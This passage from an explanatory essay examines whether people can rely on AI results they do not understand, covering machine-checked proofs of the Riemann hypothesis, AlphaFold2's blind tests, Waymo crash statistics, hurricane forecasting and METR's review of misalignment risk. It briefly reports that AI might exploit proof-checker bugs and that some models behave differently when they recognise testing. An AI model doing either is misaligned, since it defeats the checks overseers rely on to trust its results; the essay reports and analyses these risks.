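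But in the university trial, experts were still around to design the teaching and recognize a bad explanation. Lovett argues that people can check AI's work only if they have deep knowledge of their own, which AI may keep them from acquiring. If the last expert in a field is gone, students who learn it from an AI have nobody to tell them whether they have learned it correctly. This matters less if they can test what they have learned, as a chemist can test a theory of Fogbank by making some and seeing whether it works. But a historian with a wrong theory of why an empire fell may never find out, and may teach it to others.

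The continuity reply is therefore convincing for fields in which people can discover their mistakes by checking their work against nature or a machine, but less convincing where the only test of good work is the opinion of someone who already does it well. Lovett also assumes that AI will keep needing human oversight, and accepts that the problem would be different if it did not.

### How to tell whether the last expert is gone

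Numbers of jobs cannot settle whether a chain has lost its last expert. A person can hold the title of engineer without being able to explain the brakes, and someone who retired ten years ago may remember them perfectly. It would be better to choose a particular part of a system and look for anyone, inside the organization or outside it, who can do three things without AI:

- explain why the part works as it does and what would make it fail,
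- predict the effect of a change before anyone makes it,
- find a fault that testers have deliberately put in.

If several people can do this, the chain is intact for that part. If nobody can, testers could give former experts a few weeks of practice and test them again, since a lapsed skill may come back quickly, as a language does. If that fails too, the last expert is gone, and the next test is whether a new team can work the thing out from records and experiments. If it can, the case is like Fogbank. If capable teams repeatedly failed with plenty of time and money, that would be good evidence for the discontinuity view, because people would then be unable to recover the missing knowledge.

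Testing newcomers takes longer because researchers would have to assign trainees at random to learn with or without AI, then compare their unaided work years later. Medical researchers have done only part of this. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a review of five randomized trials with 3,158 patients, found that less experienced doctors detected more adenomas with AI. It identifies the effect on their later work without AI as the most important question for future research.

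Professions could also test their new members every year without AI, as programming contests already do, and publish how many pass. That number would give a much earlier warning than the total number of experts. In the illustration, it would fall by three quarters as soon as the first affected trainees took the test, when the field still had nearly all of its 40 experts and could ask them to teach.

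## What is missing when a result is certain but not understood

Losing the last human expert does the most harm where outsiders cannot check the work. In mathematics, by contrast, software can now confirm that a proof is correct even if no person has followed it. If people still lose something when AI proves a theorem, it is something other than reliability, so mathematics is a good test of what understanding adds by itself.

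### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs down to the basic rules of logic. Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the most popular one among mathematicians. A user writes definitions, a theorem and its proof in Lean's language, and a small part of the program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones. The proof can cite anything in Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems. Writing such proofs used to take a great deal of work. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days.

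People still have to trust the proof checker. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers in 2026, and that some people worried an AI asked for a proof might exploit a bug instead. He had not seen one try this unless told to. Lean's developers recommend running a proof through several independently written checkers, which are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner wrote one called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false theorem.

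People also have to trust that the formal statement says what its author meant. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers, but someone might write it in Lean as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so that claim is false. People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made the statement true but trivial would be more dangerous, because someone could prove it without noticing the error.

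Buzzard also found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, the code did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a hasty reader could easily have assumed so. Someone therefore has to understand what a theorem says, even if not how it is proved.

### The four-color theorem

Long before Lean, mathematicians argued about proofs they could not follow. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that no two neighboring regions match. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 configurations and checked them by computer, which took more than 1,000 hours.

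In "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that no mathematician could survey the whole of the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem. He imagined Martians with a brilliant mathematician named Simon, who proves many theorems in the usual way and then starts announcing new ones without proof. The other Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought that appealing to a computer was much the same, except that we have better evidence for the reliability of computers than the Martians have for Simon's. He concluded that the four-color theorem rested partly on experiment, and that mathematicians who accepted it had changed what they meant by a proof.

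Later work answered part of this objection. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the theorem in another proof assistant, so people no longer had to trust the original programs, though they still had to trust a computer.

*On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs* (Ng, 2026) quotes at length from a 1994 essay by the mathematician and Fields Medalist William Thurston. Thurston thought the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem or its proof. He believed people wanted to understand the result as well as know that it was true. He compared them to someone who prints out the first 10,000 primes and then finds that the list is not what they wanted. He expected formal proofs to become part of mathematicians' everyday work and welcomed this, but thought proofs that people can follow would still matter most.

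Thurston's essay also describes damage he did without a computer. In the 1970s he proved theorem after theorem about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years most other people had left the field, although many good questions remained. He thought his papers had been hard for outsiders to learn from, and that he had left others little chance of credit. A fast supply of correct results can drive people out of a subject even when the person producing them understands them.

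### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, implies a tight limit on how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, which is too high by about 38,000. The hypothesis guarantees that this error is less than about 1.1 million, and it gives a similar limit for larger numbers. Few mathematicians doubted it. Computers had confirmed the first 12 trillion relevant cases, and mathematicians had spent a century proving theorems that assumed it (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*).

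On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and of a more general version, which he had found with the company's model Claude. He published it only as Lean code, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof was correct. Experts had vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement. Several checkers written by different people, including con-leche, accepted the proof.

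No human had read all of the AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, and Alpöge himself had not yet mastered much of the mathematics it used. A written version would run to about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them, and put this proof last.

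Work on making the proof easier to understand went quickly at first. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, other Anthropic staff and Claude rewrote it in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, and produced a 300,000-line edition for readers. Michael Rubinstein, who checked both the original and the short version, also used three companies' AI models to write a 265-page guide. According to his page, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), the guide reduces the problem to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms and does not prove any of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation that also leaves the main arithmetic bound unproved.

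These gaps are in the same place. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated map of the argument, divides it into 14 components and locates the difficulty in one estimate about sums over primes. By early December people could explain fairly well why the hypothesis follows from an estimate of this kind, but had not yet written out in ordinary mathematics why the estimate holds.

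So the proof does not look essentially opaque. It is more like the old banking software that nobody understands but somebody could learn. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the proof's ideas to take years. If experts still could not explain the estimate after many years of trying, the discontinuity view would have a much better example.

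### What mathematicians fear losing

Many mathematicians had already objected to how AI was changing their field. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published on June 2, 2026 and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, lists values that its signatories want to preserve. One is that a proof gives people both certainty and an understanding of why its conclusion is true. Another is that nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand an argument. The signatories also worry about errors in translating between formal and ordinary mathematics, and about AI models that use people's work without citing it.

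On September 11, three days after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, 25 Fields Medallists, including Terence Tao, Peter Scholze and Maryna Viazovska, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). More than 7,000 people had signed it within a week. The medallists argue that solving famous problems was always a means to understanding. A solution used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until a student could learn them from a textbook. AI companies treat the problems as benchmarks and often announce solutions before anyone has isolated the new ideas. The medallists fear that mass-producing true-or-false answers could "destroy fertile ground" and stop mathematicians from passing on ideas.

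Thurston's experience with foliations makes this fear plausible, but it also suggests that AI is not the only possible cause. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), postdoctoral researcher M. Levent Doğan writes that universities and journals have long rewarded people for producing papers, so it would be strange to blame machines for becoming very efficient at it.

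The other response is by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, who thinks the medallists' objections will seem less persuasive with time. He argues that finding longitude once took great skill, and that nobody misses the work now that satellites do it. The comparison is weak because navigators wanted to know their position, which they can get from satellites. Nguyen himself says the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, which a certified answer does not provide. He is more convincing when he says that mathematicians already build on theorems they do not fully understand. They choose what to understand, and could continue to do so.

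Some of the distress is about losing work. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes a talk at Berkeley where Ken Ono, who had left academia for the company Axiom Math, told students that the profession they were entering might cease to exist. An AI that explained every proof clearly would leave people's understanding intact but might still put many mathematicians out of work. This distress, though real, is therefore poor evidence of how much understanding we would lose.

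### Whether a proof has to make sense to people

De Toffoli and Duede say in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that for most of history, anyone who proved a theorem had to grasp the ideas that make it true. Proofs were intelligible, and mathematicians could share them. De Toffoli and Duede think a proof needs both properties to justify belief. Someone who follows a proof has her own reason to believe the theorem and needn't take anyone's word for it. De Toffoli and Duede accept that machines can check formal proofs and that many people regard these as the ideal, but think the flood of AI formalizations may lead mathematicians to a different ideal.

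This dispute is partly about the word "proof". Suppose everyone called Alpöge's code a certificate and kept "proof" for arguments that people can follow. The Riemann hypothesis would then have a certificate but, for now, no complete proof. Number theorists could still use the hypothesis, and the theorems that depend on it would no longer be conditional, so it is hard to see why the result would be an empty triumph.

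A proof that people can understand is also not guaranteed to be correct. On the day Alpöge released his code, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. Torres reports that another mathematician had been reading it for months, but within about eight hours of the posting, several people using AI models had told Vakil of problems. De Toffoli and Duede know that mathematicians sometimes mistake a faulty argument for a proof, but the draft still shows how much a formal check can add to careful reading.

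Their point about taking someone's word does not depend on what people call a proof. A mathematician who believes the Riemann hypothesis because Lean accepted it is relying on software and hardware, and probably on the people who ran them. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He said he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic had to lend him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. This is a difficulty for the Leiden signatories' hope that nobody should need special equipment.

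But few people could check a very long human proof alone either, and De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that mathematicians have to trust one another outside their own specialties. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat a Lean check without knowing much number theory. Hardwig wanted a chain of trust to end with a person who has the evidence, whereas this one ends with evidence that anyone may test but nobody has understood. That may well be better than relying on a few experts if the only question is whether the theorem is true.

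Mathematicians gained certainty that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they still lack ideas they can use. This is not a loss in the ordinary sense, because nobody knew why the hypothesis was true before November 20 either. But mathematicians had reason to expect that whoever solved the problem would have to find those ideas and could teach them to others, and they have lost that. De Toffoli and Duede are right about this, though it would be clearer to say that proving a theorem no longer requires understanding it than to say that nobody has proved it.

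### Cases in which people gained

In other cases AI has made people more certain of an old theorem, or given them a new proof they can read. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Timothy Nguyen says its proof is spread over thousands of pages and decades of work, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. By November 2026 Axiom Math had announced a formally verified proof, meaning one that a computer has checked.

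The statement of the classification is harder to check than that of the Riemann hypothesis. It depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, which fit no general pattern. In November, Buzzard wrote in a Xena post that he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of these groups. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's code proved it. This is decent evidence, since a wrong definition would often make the theorem false and so impossible to prove. But it is odd to rely on a proof to confirm what the theorem says. The formal version also does not by itself give anyone a better view of the whole argument.

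People could understand more of a result about fluids. In November 2026 Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, with heavy AI assistance, proved that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up, reaching infinite values in a finite time. These equations describe an idealized fluid without friction. The proof is accompanied by Lean code, but it also has a written version that other mathematicians can read, and Tao ranked it as the most digested of the new results.

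Three people could do this for one theorem. Doing it for the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October would be much harder, so how much people understand depends on how many are willing and able to do this work, and on whether anyone pays them.

AI can also add certainty to an argument its author already understands. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how mathematicians can now use AI to verify their own papers. But the formal proof has to match the written one. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not match the written proof that came with it. The theorem is proved, but someone who studied the written proof would have learned a different argument from the one Lean checked.

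### What mathematics produces

David Bessis, a former research mathematician, thinks theorems were never the hard part of mathematics. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), he describes a theorem from one of his own papers that was easy to state and prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it simple to express. Other mathematicians later built on those definitions, and a 700-page book filled in much of what he had left out. Bessis used one of the definitions to solve a well-known problem, which did far more for his reputation than the definitions had. He calls the David who solved the problem a "social parasite" of the David who wrote the definitions.

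Bessis distinguishes official math, the formal system of axioms and theorems, from secret math, the intuitions and mental habits that let people work with it. The profession mostly gives credit for official math, which explains his subtitle, *How AI could destroy mathematics and barely touch it*. If machines can prove theorems easily, proving one will no longer show that a person has done the secret math, and mathematicians may lose their way of getting recognition and jobs for it.

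Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, mostly agrees, but points out that knowing a statement is true can have enormous value even if the proof is ugly. If AI settled a question that had bothered him for years, he would be interested but would consider the work unfinished until he understood the answer. This position seems the most sensible, and it fits the case of the Riemann hypothesis, where the theorem became useful at once and people began looking for the ideas behind it the same day.

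Bessis also leaves open whether AI could choose good concepts, as people do through secret math. If AI could choose such concepts and teach them to people, it might repair much of the damage he fears. Sernau relied on AI to write his short proof, and Rubinstein relied on it to write his guide. These are early signs that AI can at least help people simplify and explain.

### Fields without a proof checker

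In mathematics, the argument is separate from whatever produced it, so people can check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without knowing how Claude works inside. A diagnosis from an opaque model comes with no comparable argument to check. A theorem also stays proved, whereas a diagnostic system may get worse after an update or when it is used on different patients.

Understanding therefore helps catch mistakes in medicine, a task that proof checkers have partly taken over in mathematics. A doctor who doesn't follow a diagnosis may fail to notice that it is wrong, whereas a number theorist who didn't follow a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be in no danger of relying on a false theorem. Mathematical examples thus make understanding look less important than it is in other fields.

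The example of mathematics may also make understanding look more important than it is elsewhere. Besides any value it has in itself, understanding a proof gives mathematicians methods for the next problem and helps them decide which problems are worth solving. Many chose their profession for these reasons. Patients mostly want to get well, and streetcar passengers want to reach the next stop. If a system were as certain to cure people as Lean is to reject a false proof, few patients would feel they had lost much by not understanding it.

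Doctors, engineers and officials who use AI they cannot follow have no such certainty, partly because nobody can define a good treatment as exactly as Mathlib's contributors stated the Riemann hypothesis. They have to judge the AI by tests and by how well it has worked before.

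## Whether a record of good results can replace understanding

A track record is a system's past results, in tests or in use, that people take as evidence of how it will perform. The streetcar passenger relies mostly on a track record. He has ridden the car hundreds of times and it has always stopped, so he expects it to stop today. Defenders of the continuity view think doctors and scientists can rely on opaque AI for the same reason. They have a good case when a system has a long record on tasks similar to the one it will do next, but the case is much weaker for rare disasters, because a dangerous system can run for years without causing one.

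### Reliability as a reason for belief

Humphreys held that computer simulations are essentially opaque to human beings, which seems to mean that nobody is justified in believing their results. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, agree that simulations are opaque but reject that conclusion. Their theory, computational reliabilism, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. On their account, a scientist is justified in believing a result because a reliable simulation produced it, even if nobody could follow all the steps.

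Goldman's example is an espresso machine. A bad machine may make one good cup by luck, and that cup tastes the same as a good cup from a reliable machine. But the owner of the reliable machine can expect another good cup tomorrow. Nobody can taste this tendency directly, so people have to infer it from other evidence. Durán and Formanek describe four sources of such evidence for simulations:

- *Verification and validation.* Verification means checking that the program correctly solves the equations of the scientists' model. Validation means comparing its results with measurements of the real world.
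- *Robustness analysis.* Researchers build models with different structures and see whether they give the same result. Two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy, one of individual people and the other of travel between regions, agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak. They differed by 5 to 10 percent on how many people would catch it.
- *A history of successes and failures.* Programmers reuse techniques that have worked before and drop those that have not.
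- *Expert knowledge.* Specialists choose the assumptions and judge whether the results fall within a plausible range. Durán and Formanek consider this a rather weak source by itself for most simulations, because experts can be idiosyncratic.

Computational reliabilism fits simulations better than trained AI models. Programmers usually write a simulation from equations that scientists already understand, so they can check it against those equations, and experts know roughly what to expect. A trained network may have no such equations behind it. *From understanding to justifying*, which applies the theory to AI that evaluates forensic evidence, looks for signs of reliability in how people design, use and maintain a system and its data. These signs are useful, but the case for trusting a trained model depends more on how good its results have been than it does for a simulation.

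Buijsman and Durán (2024) acknowledge in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* that computational reliabilism does not settle how the different kinds of evidence fit together, or for what range of cases a model is reliable. They discuss a neural network that researchers trained to imitate part of a climate model. It was accurate on the test data but failed when sea-surface temperatures rose by more than 4 degrees Celsius, which was beyond anything in its training. This is a serious limitation because people use climate models to study warming.

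Each source of evidence also has to be reliable. Suppose a simulation of how neighborhoods become segregated needs random numbers to start, but the program that supplies them does not produce random ones. Scientists could not trust the result, however good the rest of the model was. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of reliable processes ends.

### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

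In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London defended opaque medical AI by pointing out that doctors have long relied on treatments they could not explain. He cited aspirin and lithium. Doctors have used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century without being certain why it works. He also cited Aristotle's remark that people with experience and no theory often get better results than people who know only the theory.

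London thought doctors' theories had often done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, and it took a series of clinical trials to show they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because the people taking the vitamins had more lung cancer and a higher death rate than those who weren't. London concluded that preferring a simpler model to a more accurate one can lead to deaths, and that a general liking for explanations is not enough to justify it.

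He did not think a good score was enough to justify using a system everywhere. He wanted regulators to approve each system only for the tasks on which people had tested it, using data from varied hospitals. Trials would then compare how patients fared with the system and with ordinary care. Measuring this is important because a more accurate system does not always make patients healthier. Doctors may misread its output, or trust it when they should not.

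The history London recounts is good evidence that a well-run trial can be a better guide than a plausible theory. But a trial of an AI system may not remain a good guide for as long as a drug trial does. A lithium tablet made today is chemically the same as one made 50 years ago, and the bodies of the people who take it have changed little. Hatherley pointed out that AI systems and the data hospitals give them can both change much faster.

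### AlphaFold2's blind test

Ortmann's argument that people can rely on an opaque system without trusting anyone who understands it depends on how well scientists tested AlphaFold2. They did this in a contest called CASP, which the biologist John Moult and others started in 1994. At the time, researchers were announcing successes in predicting the shapes of proteins, but some of them may already have known the answers. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, explain how CASP prevents this:

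1. Experimenters who have worked out a protein's shape, or are about to, keep it secret and give the organizers only its chain of amino acids.
2. Teams of predictors receive the chain and submit their predicted shapes.
3. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results, without knowing which team made which prediction.

The main score runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted shape over the real one and measure the distance between corresponding points. They calculate the percentage of points that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a meter) of their counterparts, then average the four percentages. A prediction with 60 percent of its points within 1 ångström, 90 percent within 2, and all of them within 4 would score 87.5. A score around 20 is close to random, and predictions above 95 are as accurate as models built from experiments.

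In 2020 AlphaFold2's median score was 92.4. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that its median backbone error was 0.96 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångström for the next best method.

The results were so good that one assessor said the team, which he knew only as group 427, had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. Lupas and colleagues tested this with a receptor whose shape they had failed to work out from their X-ray data for almost a decade. The answer could not have been leaked, because nobody knew it. They entered the receptor in the contest, and group 427's prediction was accurate enough for them to solve the structure.

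Jumper and colleagues also tested AlphaFold2 on 3,144 protein chains whose experimental structures came out after its training data ended. The median error was 1.46 ångströms, somewhat worse but still very good. AlphaFold2 estimates how accurate each part of its prediction is, and these estimates matched the actual accuracy fairly well.

*Of Opaque Oracles* concludes that it is reasonable to depend on such a system if researchers have shown by experiment that it is reliable in the context where people will use it, and if those researchers deserve trust. AlphaFold2 meets both conditions for single proteins about as well as one could hope. The restriction to a context is essential because success in one context may not carry over to another. In the 2024 contest, AI methods again predicted single proteins about as accurately as experiments could confirm, but they did badly on RNA, a related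 kind of molecule, when they had no similar known structure to start from. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, think the likely reason is that scientists have determined far fewer RNA structures, so the methods have had less to learn from.

### What the record leaves out

Koskinen objects that theories based on reliability leave out the trust between accountable people that science depends on. Ortmann's version keeps part of that trust, since the testers have to be honest and competent, but it no longer requires anyone to be able to vouch for the grounds of a particular result. People also can't tell from a record of errors alone which errors are acceptable, so they still have to make the value judgments that Koskinen described.

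Zakharova, in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, points out that scientists use most of AlphaFold's predictions without testing them. In drug research, for example, a team may take a protein's predicted shape from the database and use other software to design molecules that fit it. The laboratory then tests the molecules but not the shape. Testing every shape would be impractical and would make the predictions pointless.

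Zakharova thinks this is a problem for computational reliabilism, because scientists have neither a measurement nor a theory of folding to compare a new prediction with. Knowing that AlphaFold is usually right does not amount to scientific knowledge of one particular protein, just as knowing that only one ticket in a million wins a lottery does not amount to knowing that your own ticket will lose. Scientists also would not count a guru's predictions as knowledge just because the guru had often been right about future Nobel Prizes.

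But someone who doesn't know that her lottery ticket will lose would still be foolish to spend the prize money in advance. Similarly, a biologist can sensibly start work from a predicted protein shape without knowing that it is correct, particularly if a later experiment would expose a serious mistake. Track records are also usually meant to help people judge untested cases, as when engineers test a few hundred light bulbs to learn about the ones their factory will sell. The tested cases need to be typical, however, and the proteins that experimenters manage to measure may be easier to predict than the rest.

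Zakharova argues that AlphaFold may have learned a general principle of protein folding, and that science as an institution can know this principle even if no scientist does. This argument is more speculative than the case for relying on the predictions. Buijsman and Durán quote two structural biologists who think AlphaFold has learned the results of folding but not how it happens. For instance, it can correctly predict the shape of a single hemoglobin chain, although that chain would never exist in nature without its partner chains and heme, an iron-containing molecule.

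In *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* (2025), Schmidt, Putora and Fijten consider a doctor who uses an opaque AI system to predict whether a patient's breast cancer will return. The doctor has evidence that the system is reliable, but AI systems sometimes malfunction, and he has no way to check this prediction. They argue that if he believes the prediction and it is correct, he is merely lucky to be right. They hold that his belief is not knowledge if, from his perspective, it could easily have been false, especially when so much is at stake.

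This standard may be too strict, since a doctor who reads a blood test cannot check the laboratory's work either. But the laboratory's staff can notice a faulty machine and repeat the test. A doctor who uses an opaque system needs a similar safeguard, such as a second system that is unlikely to fail in the same way. Without one, the patient has to decide about treatment from how often the system is right about other people. That may still be the best evidence available, and a doctor who ignored it because it fell short of knowledge could harm the patient.

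### How long a clean record has to be

Statistics can show how much confidence a clean record justifies. Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the others. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians usually look for the failure rate at which a record this clean would occur only 5 percent of the time:

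(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. So np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 100 such trials, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million trials takes about 3 million trials without a failure. The standard for critical aircraft systems is less than one failure in a billion hours. To show this by testing alone, one test unit would have to run for about 340,000 years without a failure.

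The trials also have to be independent. If a model makes a certain mistake whenever a scan comes from a particular machine, the mistake will not show up in a million scans from other machines. When many hospitals use copies of the same model, one flaw can affect all of them at once.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Road crashes in the United States killed about 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars were no more deadly, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by that rate). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same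 fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone before selling them.

Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has driven almost the shorter of these distances. By the end of June 2026, it had counted more than 270 million miles without a human driver. Even if nobody had died, that would be slightly too few to rule out a death rate as high as the national one. One death would raise the distance needed to about 435 million miles.

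The record for injuries is much more informative, because injuries are more common. Waymo calculates that its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 percent. This implies about 185 such crashes, where human drivers would have had more than 1,000. Chance alone would rarely change a count of 185 by more than about 15 percent, so it cannot explain so large a difference. Waymo also reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries.

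These are the company's own figures, but outside evidence is broadly similar. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The streetcar passenger could reasonably ride in one of these taxis even if neither they nor anyone they know understands why its software brakes when it does.

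But this conclusion applies only to the kind of driving in the record. Waymo compares its cars with people driving on surface streets, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars have driven only on city roads that the company had already mapped. An average can also hide a place where the cars do worse, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out one city. In November 2026, Waymo stopped its driverless freeway rides nationwide. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) explains that the cars had repeatedly had trouble in construction zones and that California regulators had called them an "imminent hazard". Hundreds of millions of miles on city streets had not shown how the cars would handle freeway roadworks.

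### When past results are a good guide

The examples so far suggest five conditions under which people can rely on a record without understanding the system:

- *The coming cases resemble the past ones.* New conditions break this link, as higher sea temperatures did for the climate network and freeway construction did for the taxis.
- *Outcomes are quick and clear.* A car either hits something or does not. A doctor may wait ten years to learn whether a patient's cancer returns, and if a high-risk prediction led to stronger treatment, a healthy patient does not show that the prediction was wrong.
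- *There are enough failures to count.* Waymo's injury figures meet this condition, but its death figures do not. The rarer and worse a failure is, the less anyone can learn by waiting for it.
- *The system stays the same.* If a company updates its cars' software, miles driven with the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one.
- *The system behaves in tests as it does in use.* Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that cut emissions only during laboratory tests, and some AI models also behave differently when they recognize that people are testing them.

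AlphaFold2 meets these conditions well for single proteins. Experimenters keep publishing new structures that can be used to test it, and each version stays the same after release. Most systems meet only some of the conditions. When one condition fails, more data of the same kind will not help. For example, if a self-driving car has been tested only on city streets, another million miles there would still include no freeway construction zones.

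### Hurricanes and catastrophes

Hurricane forecasting comes close to meeting all five. A forecaster predicts a storm's position and strength up to five days ahead. Within a week everyone knows where the storm went, and anyone can measure the error in miles. People's reactions to the forecast do not change the storm, so they do not spoil the test.

The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Google DeepMind's model makes three-day forecasts as good, on average, as earlier models' two-day forecasts. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry compared the model with the center's official forecasts through September 6 of the 2026 season. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30 percent at five days, and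 their strength about as well.

Generative models can also hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods. In *From Hallucination to Reliability*, Rathkopf (2025) uses AlphaFold and the weather model GenCast as case studies to argue that scientists can deal with this by assessing how well a model captures the phenomenon, rather than focusing on its data. Forecasters can make this assessment with every storm.

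Even so, one season is a short record. Forecasters issue many forecasts for each storm, but a model that misjudges the winds steering a storm on Monday may well misjudge them on Tuesday, so the number of independent trials is closer to the number of storms than to the number of forecasts. A storm unlike any in the training data could also mislead the model badly. The center's forecasters limit the harm from such errors by comparing the model with others, including those based on the physics of the atmosphere, and they still make the official forecast themselves.

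A record of good results is much less able to replace understanding when the risk is a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI model. In October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that a higher risk would have come to light.

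The absence of catastrophes up to July is therefore weak evidence about later models. A ten-year-old has never caused a car crash because he has never driven, so his record is no reason to let him drive, and he will lose that protection once he can reach the pedals. Similarly, developers are trying to make their models more capable, which would remove the main reason METR gave for thinking the risk was low.

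The 3/n rule does not help here either. Using it requires defining a trial, and millions of ordinary conversations in which a model could not do great harm are not trials of what it would do if it could. People also cannot wait for enough failures to estimate a rate, since a single failure might be a disaster. Each new model is a different system, so its developers would have to start counting again.

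METR relied on both the record and its view of why nothing had gone wrong. That view is a modest kind of understanding. It does not require anyone to follow a model's internal computations, but it was enough to identify a change that would make the record a poor guide.

### Warnings of failures nobody has seen

A record contains only failures that have already happened, but people who understand why a method works can sometimes foresee where it will fail. *Starting at Go* compares AlphaFold with the astronomer Johannes Kepler's laws, which accurately predicted the orbits of planets before anyone could explain why the laws worked. Isaac Newton later found the principles behind them. Those principles imply that planets pull on one another, so no planet should follow Kepler's laws exactly.

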